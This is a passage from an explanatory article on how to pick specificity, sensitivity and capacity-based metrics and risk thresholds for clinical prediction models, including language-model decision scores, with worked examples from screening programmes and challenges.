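The two ROC curves cross where sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. Model A therefore has higher sensitivity at any fixed specificity above 75%, and model B has higher specificity at any fixed sensitivity above 75%. People rarely fix either measure below 75%, so which model is better here usually depends on which measure they fix.

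A fixed specificity limits false alarms but not misses, so a model could miss all 500 patients and still meet a requirement of 90% specificity. Fixing the sensitivity instead limits misses but allows any number of false alarms, since flagging everyone meets any sensitivity requirement. This seems the natural choice when a miss is the worse error, and it selects the better model in the running example at r = 50. At r = 5 it would select the wrong one, because model A at 90% specificity has a lower total cost than model B at 90% sensitivity.

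Van Calster and colleagues' objection to the partial AUC applies here too, because the same requirement can imply very different risk thresholds. To reach 90% sensitivity, model A has to flag patients with a risk as low as 1.5%, while model B flags only those with a risk of at least 13.6%. A doctor who considers a risk of 1.5% too low to act on should not accept the requirement for model A.

### Partial AUC

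The partial AUC covers a range of specificities or sensitivities, so it depends less on one exact level. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average of the other measure over that range. Between 90% and 100% specificity, sensitivity averages 30% for model A and 15% for model B. Between 90% and 100% sensitivity, specificity averages 17.5% for A and 35% for B. Which model ranks higher again depends on whether the analyst restricts specificity or sensitivity.

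For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues calculated a partial AUC of 0.14 for sensitivities above 80%. The maximum for that range is 0.20, so the specificity averages 70%. The full AUC is 0.91, and a reader who compared the two numbers directly would get the wrong impression. Many analysts therefore rescale the partial area so that a model no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1:

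standardized partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (area − chance area) / (maximum area − chance area)]

Between 90% and 100% specificity, the area under the ROC curve is 0.005 for a model that performs at chance and 0.1 for a perfect model. Rescaling changes model A's area from 0.03 to 0.63 and model B's from 0.015 to 0.55, which makes a twofold difference in average sensitivity look small. The range also includes specificities close to 100%, at which a hospital would flag almost no patients.

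### A limit on the number of flags

Sometimes the limit applies to all flags, correct or not, because a clinic has a fixed number of places. The analyst then ranks all the patients together by predicted risk, flags as many as the clinic can take, and calculates the share of patients with the outcome who were flagged. With 500 places for the 10,000 patients, model A would catch 120 of the 500 patients with the outcome (24%) and model B about 68 (14%). Model A catches more below 2,750 places, and model B catches more above that.

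In terms of the ROC curve, a clinic that can take a share m of all patients needs

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate ≤ m

The boundary is a straight line with slope −(1 − prevalence)/prevalence, which is −19 in the running example. A model does best where its ROC curve meets this line. When the outcome is rare, the line is almost vertical, so limiting the number of flags is nearly the same as fixing the specificity. When the outcome is common, the two differ because correct flags also count toward the limit.

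A limit of this kind can be right however harmful a miss is. If M is the number of places and P the number of patients with the outcome, the total cost is r × (P − TP) + (M − TP), which falls with every extra true positive whatever r is. Each false alarm takes a place that another patient could have used. The clinic can therefore choose between models without knowing r, but it needs r to decide whether more places would be worth the money.

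### Prenatal screening

Prenatal screening programmes have long reported a "detection rate" at a given "false-positive rate", which are other names for sensitivity and one minus specificity. *Down Syndrome*, a 2000 article for family doctors, reports that the triple test, a second-trimester blood test, detects 60% of pregnancies with trisomy 21 at a false-positive rate of 5%. *Contemporary prenatal diagnosis* reports that screening by the mother's age and an ultrasound measurement of the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck detected 77% of cases at the same false-positive rate in a study of 96,127 women. Using the same rate makes the two results easier to compare, although they come from different groups of women.

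The programmes limit false alarms because the follow-up procedures can cause miscarriage. After a positive result, doctors refer women for an invasive procedure, either amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling, according to ACMG, the US college of medical genetics. Patient.info's *Prenatal screening for Down's syndrome* puts the extra risk of miscarriage at 0.5–1% for amniocentesis and 1–2% for chorionic villus sampling.

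ACMG gives a frequency of about 1 in 500 live births. At that frequency, 100,000 pregnancies would include 200 affected ones. The triple test would detect 120 of them and raise 4,990 false alarms. If all the women with false alarms had amniocentesis, between 25 and 50 of them would lose an unaffected pregnancy as a result. A false positive rate of 10% would double those losses. It would also nearly double the number of procedures, because with a condition this rare the false positive rate is almost the same as the share of all women who test positive.

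In practice, laboratories apply a risk threshold to each woman. *Down Syndrome* gives the usual threshold as 1 in 270, the second-trimester risk for a 35-year-old. With t = 1/(1 + r), this threshold corresponds to r = 269. A specificity of about 95% is therefore compatible with treating a miss as far worse than a false alarm, because so few pregnancies are affected.

Wald and Bestwick (2014), in *Is the area under an ROC curve a valid measure*, tested whether AUC could replace the detection rate. They assumed that test results follow a normal distribution in both affected and unaffected people, and showed that tests with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at a given false positive rate. For example, at a false positive rate of 5%, a test with an AUC of 0.80 detects 32% of affected people if the standard deviation of results is the same in both groups, 55% if it is twice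 as large in affected people, and 8% if it is half as large.

Something similar happens with real algorithms for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure. *Comparison of first trimester preeclampsia combined screening performances with various approaches* tested several algorithms on 1,037 pregnancies in Indonesia. The table shows two of them, for preeclampsia that leads to a preterm birth.

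| Algorithm | AUC | Detected at a 10% false positive rate | Detected at a 20% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF (Fetal Medicine Foundation) | 0.866 | 70.2% | 70.5% |
| IPI | 0.869 | 66.9% | 82.1% |

FMF detects slightly more cases at a 10% false-positive rate, and IPI detects clearly more at 20%. The AUCs are nearly identical, with confidence intervals from about 0.80 to 0.93 for both, so chance may explain part of this reversal. Still, a hospital that looked only at the 10% column of *Comparison of first trimester preeclampsia combined screening performances with various approaches* would miss how much IPI improves when more false alarms are allowed. Allowing more is realistic here because a positive result leads to preventive aspirin, not an invasive procedure.

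A hospital that wants a particular false positive rate can't just copy another hospital's risk threshold. In *Mapping Preeclampsia Risk Thresholds to Screen-Positive Rates in Routine First-Trimester Screening*, Mureșan, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) audited 5,493 pregnancies at a Romanian centre that uses the FMF algorithm. They point out that the share of women above a given threshold depends on which measurements were available and on how risk is distributed in the population.

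### Glaucoma competitions

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and treatment can slow the loss of vision but not reverse it. *AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition for algorithms that detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. The organisers had about 113,000 photographs from 500 US screening centres. Half of each team's ranking depended on sensitivity at 95% specificity and on the standardized partial AUC between 90% and 100% specificity, and the other half on recognising photographs too poor to assess. The organisers chose high specificities because glaucoma is fairly rare, so screening is cost-effective only if it produces few false alarms.

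The best of the 14 teams reached a sensitivity of 85% at 95% specificity. Its standardized partial AUC was 0.90, which corresponds to an average sensitivity of about 81% over the range. The human experts who labelled the photographs had a sensitivity of 86% at 94% specificity. Because they gave only labels, they have a single operating point, and their sensitivity at exactly 95% specificity can't be calculated. The comparison may also overstate the experts' performance, because de Vente and colleagues measured each expert against final labels that the expert had helped decide.

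A second competition, JustRAIGS, used photographs from the same collection and also asked teams to name the signs of glaucoma behind each referral. Its design document, *Justified Referral in AI Glaucoma Screening* (Vermeer, Lemij and colleagues, 2024), requires a specificity of at least 95% so that the positive predictive value is high enough at a low prevalence. The results paper, *JustRAIGS*, reports that the best of the nine teams again reached 85% sensitivity.

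The arithmetic supports the organisers' reasoning. About 3.2% of the training photographs showed glaucoma that needed a referral, a share the design document describes as representative of the general population. In 10,000 such photographs, an algorithm with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 272 of 320 cases and raise 484 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 36%. Lowering the specificity to 90% at the same sensitivity would reduce that value to 22%. About 16% of the test set were glaucoma cases, which would raise the positive predictive value at 95% specificity to 76%. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on prevalence, so the organisers could include more glaucoma cases in the test set without distorting the score.

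The reason given for the 95% specificity limit concerns false alarms and does not address the harm of leaving glaucoma untreated. As a rough check on that limit, lowering specificity to 90% would add 484 false alarms and catch at most the 48 remaining cases, or about one for every ten false alarms. This would not be worthwhile if a missed case were less than ten times as harmful as an unnecessary referral. If a missed case were much more harmful than that, whether the change was worthwhile would depend on how many of the 48 the algorithm would catch.

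### Coma after cardiac arrest

The PhysioNet Challenge of 2023 also allowed a false alarm rate of only 5%, but for a different reason. *Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma After Cardiac Arrest*, by Reyna, Amorim and colleagues, describes the task. Teams' algorithms used recordings of brain activity and other data from comatose patients whose hearts had been restarted to estimate the probability of a poor outcome (severe disability, a vegetative state or death). The full dataset covered 1,020 patients from seven hospitals, one of which appeared only in the hidden test set.

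A false alarm in this task is a prediction of a poor outcome for a patient who would have recovered. Doctors who believe such a prediction may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. A miss means continuing to treat a patient who will not recover. Reyna and colleagues call the false alarm much more serious, and they cite recommendations from professional societies that prognostic tests should have a false positive rate of at most 5%.

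The cost ratio r is therefore below 1, which justifies a strict specificity. If a false alarm were 20 times as harmful as a miss, r would be 0.05 and the risk threshold about 95%. A developer who used the same metric for an alarm that warns nurses of a patient's deterioration would be applying a limit designed for the opposite case, because a miss is usually the worse error there.

The score was the sensitivity across all hospitals, using predictions made 72 hours after the heart restarted, with a false positive rate of at most 5% at each hospital. In the competition's first phase, the limit applied to all the data together. The organisers then announced a separate limit for each hospital in *Launching the official phase for the PhysioNet Challenge 2023* (PhysioNet Challenge, 2023). The change matters for safety because, if two hospitals each had 100 patients who would recover, a pooled limit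 could allow 10 false alarms at one hospital instead of 5.

A separate limit for each hospital is also stricter in small samples. The test set contained 30% of the patients, an average of about 44 per hospital. At any hospital where fewer than 20 test patients recovered, a single false alarm would push the false alarm rate above 5%, so the limit allowed none.

The winning team scored 0.792, meaning its algorithm identified about 79% of the patients with a poor outcome while keeping false alarms within the limit. The next two teams scored 0.787 and 0.718. All three had scored above 0.95 on the training data, so those scores greatly overstated how well the algorithms performed on new patients.

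Some of the false alarms that matter most may also be missing from the data. Reyna and colleagues raise the concern that a poor prognosis can be self-fulfilling. If doctors withdrew life support from a patient who could have recovered, the record shows a death, and an algorithm's prediction of a poor outcome counts as a true positive. The real false alarm rate could then be higher than 5%.

### Chagas disease and the top 5%

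The 2025 challenge limited how many patients a model could flag. Chagas disease is a parasitic infection, found mainly in Latin America, that can damage the heart years after infection. Blood tests can confirm it, but many regions have too few of them. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams used electrocardiograms to decide which patients should have a blood test first. The score was the share of all infected patients who were among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The challenge used 5% because that is roughly the testing capacity in the region. If patients had tied predictions at the cut-off, the score was the average over all ways of breaking the tie.

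About 2% of the patients in the validation and test data were infected, so a perfect algorithm could score 1. That score would be impossible if there were more infected patients than tests. If 10% of patients were infected, for example, no algorithm could score above 0.5. *Highest possible challenge score* (Haidamous, 2025), a participant's post on the competition's forum, points out that in such cases a perfect algorithm could score the same as one that made mistakes further down the list.

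The scores varied greatly between groups of patients.

| Data | Patients | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation | many with symptoms | 0.279 |
| REDS-II, test | many with symptoms | 0.275 |
| SaMi-Trop 3, test | many with symptoms | 0.236 |
| ELSA-Brasil, test | largely without symptoms | 0.100 |

The organisers had adjusted the first three datasets to an infection rate of about 2%, the natural rate in ELSA-Brasil, so prevalence does not explain the fall. Electrocardiograms show heart damage, which most infected people in ELSA-Brasil did not yet have. Reyna and colleagues write in their longer article on the challenge that ELSA-Brasil best resembles the population a national screening campaign would examine.

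A score of 0.100 means 90% of infected people do not get a test, but testing a random 5% of people would miss 95%. ELSA-Brasil contains 13,739 people, about 280 of them infected, and a capacity of 5% allows 687 tests. Random testing would find about 14 infected people, the median algorithm 28 and the winning team's algorithm 35.

Missing an infection is almost certainly worse than giving someone an unnecessary blood test, which in most settings would be a reason to lower the threshold. Here the laboratories could not carry out the extra tests, so the limit is right for as long as the shortage lasts. A region with twice the capacity should compare the algorithms again on the top 10%, because a different one might be best there.

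### When a model returns only a label

All these metrics need a graded score. A model that outputs only yes or no has a single operating point because there is no threshold for the analyst to move. Suppose such a model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The only way to reach a specificity of 90% is to ignore half of its flags at random, which lowers the sensitivity to 35%. A model with the same operating point and a graded score would usually do better, because the analyst could drop the lowest-scoring flags first.

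Large language models often answer medical questions in this way, but many of them calculate a suitable score internally. Before producing a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and ignore the rest:

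score = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

Choosing the more probable answer is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, which can be very unsuitable. When asked whether chest X-rays were free of abnormal findings, MedGemma-27B, a medical model that can read images, always answered no, so it labelled every X-ray as abnormal. Yet its scores separated normal from abnormal X-rays well, with an AUC of 0.921. With the threshold lowered to 0.005, the model correctly classified 94.5% of the normal X-rays as normal, but it also classified 30% of the abnormal ones as normal.

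That second number results from how Wienholt and colleagues chose the threshold. They maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity on a separate set of images, which gives a missed abnormality no extra weight beyond that due to prevalence. A hospital that considered 30% too many could use the same scores but choose a threshold that flags a required share of abnormal X-rays. The model would then clear fewer normal ones.

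Another option is to ask the model to write a probability, but this worked less well for MedGemma-27B. Averaged over the findings in the same collection of X-rays, the AUC was 0.743 for written probabilities, 0.777 for the unadjusted probability of "yes" and 0.819 for the score in the formula. The score was significantly better than written probabilities on five of six datasets. Computing the score requires access to the token probabilities, which open-weight models provide. Some newer systems, such as the proprietary Jev, return a probability with each decision.

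Such a score is not necessarily a calibrated risk, and it can change with the wording of the question. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Qwen3-8B to predict which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. About 16% of them died within that time. The table shows results for several prompts at a threshold of 0.5, and for one prompt with a threshold fitted to other patients from the same hospital. All figures are averages over 11 types of cancer.

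| Prompt | Predicted to die | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 69% | 46.9% | 0.828 |
| Revised wording | 36% | 75.1% | 0.858 |
| Revised wording with five similar patients as examples | 18% | 82.8% | 0.818 |
| Revised wording with a fitted threshold | 9% | 86.5% | 0.858 |

Adding examples raised accuracy but lowered the AUC. The model became less likely to predict death, which made its labels more accurate, but it ranked the patients less well. Changing the threshold without adding any examples raised accuracy even more. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend metrics that do not depend on a threshold. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity would also avoid the problem, because the analyst resets the threshold for every prompt, so a general tendency to answer "death" more or less often has no effect.

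With the fitted threshold, the model predicts death for only 9% of patients when 16% die, so it would miss more than two fifths of the deaths even if all those predictions were correct. The most accurate threshold is probably much too high for an oncology team that wants to arrange early follow-up for patients who may die soon, but the team could choose a lower one using the same scores.

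## Where the cost ratio and the required specificity come from

To choose a threshold for such a score, the oncology team has to decide how much worse a missed death is than an unnecessary follow-up visit. This ratio is a judgement about harm, so no dataset contains it. People can state it directly, as the number of unneeded work-ups they would accept to avoid one missed death, or as the level of risk above which they would order follow-up.

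### Three ways to state the cost ratio

The most direct way to set r is to estimate the harm of each possible result. Wynants and colleagues do this for surgery on an ovarian tumour. They estimate that 95% of women would die or become severely ill if a cancer were missed, 15% if surgeons treated it, 5% after an unnecessary operation and 0% if a benign tumour were left alone. Treating a cancer therefore prevents death or severe illness in 95 − 15 = 80% of women. This is 16 times the 5% harmed by an unnecessary operation, so r is 16 and the risk threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. Wynants and colleagues warn that reliable figures of this kind are rare. If unnecessary operations harmed 10% of women instead of 5%, r would be 8 and the threshold 11%.

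It is often easier to ask how many unneeded work-ups (the tests or treatments that follow a flag) a doctor would accept to find one case. That number is r. It excludes the work-up that finds the case, so a limit of ten operations per cancer means an r of 9.

A doctor or patient can also name the threshold t, the lowest risk that justifies a work-up. *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, a set of teaching slides (Kerr, 2021), gives the example of a woman who would want a mammogram only if her risk of breast cancer were at least 5 in 1,000. Her r is 199. Kerr inverts the ratio, dividing cost by benefit, so in the slides it would be 1/199.

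The three forms are mathematically equivalent, but people's first answers do not always make sense. *Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies using the "number needed to treat" concept* describes someone who thought a test would be useful with a 15% positive predictive value and a 70% negative predictive value. Doctors using such a test would treat a group in which 15% of patients need treatment and leave untreated a group in which 30% do. Another stated goal, 30% sensitivity and 70% specificity, can be met by flagging 30% of patients at random.

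*Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies* recommends asking doctors a question that does not mention probabilities. The doctor imagines a clinic list on which exactly one patient will benefit from treatment, and decides how long the list can be before treating everyone on it is wrong. The doctor gives two lengths, such as 8 and 16, and is uncomfortable with either choice for lengths in between. Subtracting the one patient who benefits leaves 7 to 15 unneeded treatments, so r is between 7 and 15.

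### Surveys of patients and doctors

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, studied bowel cancer screening by CT scan (CT colonography). They recruited 75 patients and 50 health professionals, and analysed answers from 122. Each participant chose between a standard scan, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% for cancer, and an imaginary better scan with a sensitivity of 95%. In 5,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, the better scan finds one more cancer. The researchers offered it at specificities from 95% down to 10% and worked out how large a fall in specificity each participant would accept. They then repeated the exercise for polyps, which a quarter of people have. The table gives the median answers.

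| Group | Extra false positives accepted per extra cancer | Per extra polyp |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,250 | 22 |
| Professionals | 1,250 | 6 |
| Both, weighted equally | 2,250 | 6 |

The polyp figures are somewhat too high because they apply the fall in specificity to all 5,000 people, including those with polyps. If the fall is applied only to people without polyps, the same answers give 16.5 for patients and 4.5 for professionals.

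A ratio in the thousands has consequences that the participants may not have wanted. They had learned that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 person in 500, so 4,250 unneeded colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. The scan would also be pointless at that ratio. The standard scan misses an average of 1.5 cancers in 5,000 people. If colonoscopy finds every cancer, sending all 5,000 people straight to colonoscopy would catch the missed cancers but add about 4,740 unneeded procedures. That is 3,160 per extra cancer, fewer than the 4,250 that the ratio allows.

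The figure for patients was also the highest that the experiment could measure. Thirty participants, 27 of them patients, would accept any loss of specificity to find the extra cancer. Of the 47 participants who at first accepted even the lowest specificity, 16 changed their minds after seeing slides about the possible harms. The experiment is good evidence that people consider a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary colonoscopy, but weak evidence for any exact value of r. Boone and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer.

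They leave open whose values should count. Professionals understand the tests better, while patients undergo them and, as members of society, pay for them. The choice matters because the patients' median is more than three times the professionals'.

Emergency doctors usually describe their tolerance as a miss rate, which in this field means the share of patients sent home who then have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack. It is one minus the negative predictive value, whereas one minus sensitivity is the share of all events that doctors miss. *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) surveyed clinicians about the miss rate they would accept. *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021) asked again, using an app to survey a convenience sample of attendees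 at a 2018 emergency medicine conference. Most were uncomfortable sending patients home even when the 30-day risk was very low.

Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey at the 2021 conference to see whether new guidelines had changed the answers. They point out that a very low acceptable miss rate also harms patients, through unnecessary admissions and procedures, hospital infections and falls.

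According to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, most emergency physicians accept a miss rate below 1%. If 1% is the lowest risk that justifies keeping a patient in hospital, r is 99. Alley and Mahler (2015) describe how Kline and colleagues weighed the harm of further testing against its benefit and calculated a figure of 2%, for which r is 49.

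A miss rate is an average over everyone sent home, whereas a threshold applies to each patient's own risk. The Dutch family doctors wanted a miss rate between 0.1% and 1.0% and at most 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals. If they meant 25 to 50 for each case found, their threshold is between 2% and 4%. The two goals are compatible because most patients below a 2% threshold have a risk well below 2%.

Even specialists can differ widely on r. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary advanced operation, while a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as harmful. The ADNEX model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on nobody across the whole range, so these clinicians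 could agree to use it without agreeing on r.

### From the cost ratio to a required specificity

Researchers developing a new test often aim for round numbers, such as a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007), in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, argued that such targets require explicit assumptions about prevalence and the costs of errors. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2016), in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, gave a formula that uses these assumptions.

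Let B be the benefit of a flag to a patient with the outcome and C the harm of a flag to a patient without it, so that r = B/C. Using the test does more good than harm if

prevalence × sensitivity × B > (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate × C

Rearranging gives the target:

sensitivity / false alarm rate > (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × r)

The right-hand side is the critical slope that determined a model's best operating point on the ROC curve. Here it is the minimum slope of a line from the lower left corner of the graph to the test's operating point. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so the false alarm rate must be below one divided by this minimum slope.

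Pepe and colleagues apply the formula to three cancers, and Kerr's slides give the calculations. One example is a marker for the recurrence of stage 1 colon cancer. The cancer returns within a year in 10% of these patients, and doctors do not normally offer them chemotherapy. Doctors do offer it to stage 3 patients, whose risk without it is 30%, so the threshold for chemotherapy can be no higher than 30%. At 30%, r is 2.33 and the target is 9/2.33, or about 3.85. A marker with a false alarm rate above 26% cannot reach it. This is the strictest target, because a lower threshold raises r and so lowers the target. At 20%, the target would be 2.25 and the highest possible false alarm rate 44%.

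The breast cancer marker would select women for two extra mammograms between their regular ones, which are two years apart. About 0.15% of women develop a cancer in that interval, or one for every 666 who don't. In the example, a panel decides that the health system should pay for extra mammograms for 250 women to catch one cancer, so r is 250 and the target is 666/250 = 2.66. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the marker has to detect only 13% of the cancers to be worth using. In 100,000 women, it would then catch 20 of the 150 cancers and raise about 5,000 false alarms, or 250 for each cancer caught.

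The requirement is much harder to meet for ovarian cancer. It affects 25 in 100,000 women aged 50 to 64 each year, or one woman for every 3,999 without it, and a positive test would lead to surgery. If nine unneeded operations per cancer are acceptable, the detection rate must be at least 3,999/9 = 444 times the false alarm rate. A marker that detects 80% of the cancers would therefore need a false alarm rate below 0.18%, or a specificity above 99.8%.

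A second test makes this more achievable. Suppose women with a positive marker have an ultrasound scan, and only those with an abnormal scan have surgery. The scan finds 75.5% of cancers and has a false alarm rate of 1.8%, a ratio of 42, so the marker's ratio only has to be 444/42 = 10.6. At a sensitivity of 80%, the marker's false alarm rate can be as high as 7.5%. In 100,000 women, the marker would flag 20 of the 25 cancers and about 7,500 other women. After the scan, 15 women with cancer and 135 without it would have surgery.

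This calculation assumes that the two tests make their errors independently, which Kerr calls a big assumption. If the women with false alarms on the marker also tended to have abnormal scans, more than 135 would have needless operations. The calculation also treats the 7,500 scans as harmless.

Other researchers have reached different specificities from the same limit of ten operations per cancer. *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection* compares blood tests at a specificity of 98%. This figure is based on an incidence of 1 in 2,500 and an ultrasound that removes nine in ten false alarms. In 2,500 women, a perfectly sensitive blood test would find the one cancer and raise 50 false alarms, and the ultrasound would leave five of them. The required specificity is higher than Kerr's 92.5% mainly because this ultrasound removes fewer false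 alarms and the researchers wanted a safety margin.

A large British trial suggests that such strict targets are attainable. *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers* reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 99.8% for repeated blood tests followed by ultrasound. Surgeons operated on 640 women and found 133 invasive cancers, or 4.8 operations per cancer. But finding a cancer early helps only if earlier treatment works better, and the formula assumes that it does. Pepe and colleagues therefore recommend studying patient outcomes even for a marker that meets its target.

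### When the requirement falls on sensitivity

Pepe's formula compares a test with flagging nobody. If the usual practice is to treat everyone, a test has to justify the cases it would miss. It is better than flagging everyone if

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity < (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × r)

The right-hand side is the same as before. If it is above 1, any test better than chance beats flagging everyone, so only the comparison with flagging nobody matters, and that comparison limits false alarms. If it is below 1, any test better than chance beats flagging nobody, and the comparison with flagging everyone limits misses. The right-hand side equals 1 when the risk threshold equals the prevalence.

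| Decision | Prevalence | r | Target | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian screening, marker alone | 0.025% | 9 | 444 | specificity above 99.8% |
| Ovarian screening, marker then ultrasound | 0.025% | 9 | 10.6 | marker specificity above 91% |
| Colon cancer recurrence | 10% | 2.33 | 3.85 | specificity above 74% |
| Interval breast cancer | 0.15% | 250 | 2.66 | specificity above 62% |
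| Running example | 5% | 50 | 0.38 | sensitivity above 62% |
| Type of surgery for an ovarian tumour | 49% | 9 | 0.12 | sensitivity above 88% |

Ovarian cancer appears in both halves of the table with the same r. It is so rare among healthy women that a test needs a very high specificity. About half of women already due for surgery on a tumour have cancer, and a model that missed more than 12% of those cancers would be worse than giving all of these women advanced surgery, even if it raised no false alarms.

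These minimums assume a test that is perfect in the other respect, so real tests have to do better. In the running example at r = 50, the share of events missed must be less than 0.38 times the specificity. Model A at 90% specificity misses 40%, above its limit of 34%. Model B at 70% specificity misses 10%, well below its limit of 27%. If the outcome affected only 1 patient in 1,000, the target at r = 50 would be 20, and the specificity would have to be above 95%. The required specificity is high here despite the high r, as in prenatal screening, because the risk threshold is well above the prevalence.

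Both conditions have a simpler form. A test is better than flagging nobody if the average risk in the flagged group, which is the positive predictive value, is above t. It is better than flagging everyone if the average risk in the unflagged group, which is one minus the negative predictive value, is below t.

Doctors can therefore set limits for the flagged and unflagged groups and work back to the sensitivity and specificity a test needs. *Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies* does this for an early-stage lymphoma of the skin that progresses rapidly in about 15% of patients. The lead investigator wanted at most two patients to receive aggressive treatment for each one who needs it, and at least 30 unflagged patients for each missed case. These limits correspond to a positive predictive value of 50% and a negative predictive value of 96.7%. At a prevalence of 15%, they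 require a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 85%. In 1,000 patients, the test would flag 125 who need the treatment and 125 who don't, and would miss 25 who need it.

### Suicide risk at 95% specificity

Most suicide prediction models have a positive predictive value below 1% for death by suicide, and some researchers have concluded that the models are useless. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues calculated how accurate a model would have to be for its use to be cost-effective. They simulated US adults with a primary care doctor, about 175 in 100,000 of whom attempt suicide each year. Patients with a high predicted risk received either safety planning with follow-up phone calls or a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers considered an option cost-effective if it cost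 the health system no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health or its equivalent).

| | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Cost per patient per year | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% (7% to 37%) | 36% (23% to 60%) |
| Positive predictive value needed, for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
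| Implied r | about 125 | about 60 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The last row is calculated by treating the required positive predictive value as the threshold t. Therapy prevents about three times as many attempts as the calls but costs eleven times as much. With therapy, each false alarm is therefore more expensive relative to the benefit of a correct flag, so the model has to be more accurate.

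Ross and colleagues compared these requirements with three existing models, whose sensitivities at 95% specificity were 26%, 33% and 48%. All three were accurate enough for the calls, but only the third was accurate enough for therapy. With a stricter limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, the calls would require a sensitivity of 57%, which none of the three reached.

The required sensitivity depends heavily on how common suicide attempts are. When Ross and colleagues halved the risk in the population, the sensitivity needed for the calls rose from 17% to 34%, and when they doubled the risk it fell to 8%. The required positive predictive value stayed between 0.77% and 0.81%, and it also hardly changed when they varied the specificity from 90% to 99%. This stability follows from the formula, in which t depends only on r.

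The main weakness is the evidence for the treatments. Most trials enrolled emergency department patients, often after a suicide attempt, and the effect may be smaller in people a model flags during routine care. If the calls worked half as well, the required sensitivity would double to 34%. Ross and colleagues consider the results strong enough to justify pilot studies but too uncertain for large-scale use. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a later review, adds that such low predictive values could cause alarm fatigue. At a predictive value of 0.8%, staff would see about 125 false alarms for every correct one.

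### Ruling out a heart attack

For chest pain, the usual standard is a negative predictive value of at least 99%, or a miss rate below 1%. With a threshold of 1%, a rule is better than keeping every patient for more tests exactly when it meets this standard. In the running example, the miss rate is 2.3% for model A at 90% specificity, 1.5% for A at 70% and 0.7% for B at 70%, so only B would meet the standard.

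The sensitivity needed to meet the standard depends on prevalence. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* cites a meta-analysis of the HEART score, a widely used score based on the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Using low scores to rule out an event had a pooled sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 47%. The table shows what these figures imply.

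| Prevalence | Miss rate of the HEART score | Sensitivity needed for a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 98.1% |

*Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019) reports that as few as 10% of emergency patients with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). At that prevalence, the score would just meet the standard. In the meta-analysis it missed events in 1.6% of low-scoring patients, which suggests that prevalence was higher in those studies. If fewer than 1% of patients had the outcome, sending everyone home would also meet the standard, so the miss rate alone cannot show that a rule is useful.

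The result also depends on what counts as an event. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* found that 2.2% of patients discharged under usual care had an event when the definition included planned procedures on narrowed arteries. The rate was 0.5% when the definition included only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures. The same discharge decisions therefore met the standard only under the narrower definition. If the definition includes less serious events, r should be lower and the acceptable miss rate higher.

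*Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* calculated four risk scores from histories that patients had entered themselves. D-HEART and T-MACS met the standard, missing events in 4 of 416 low-risk patients (0.96%) and 2 of 286 (0.70%). The HEART score and EDACS-ADP did not, missing events in 6 of 406 (1.5%) and 4 of 346 (1.2%). D-HEART would also have failed the standard with one more miss.

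### Is there any basis for a fixed level?

Van Calster and colleagues object to setting any fixed minimum for sensitivity or specificity, for the same reason they object to the partial AUC. They conclude that "there is no decision-analytic basis for this approach", even for a goal as reasonable as finding at least 90% of cancers.

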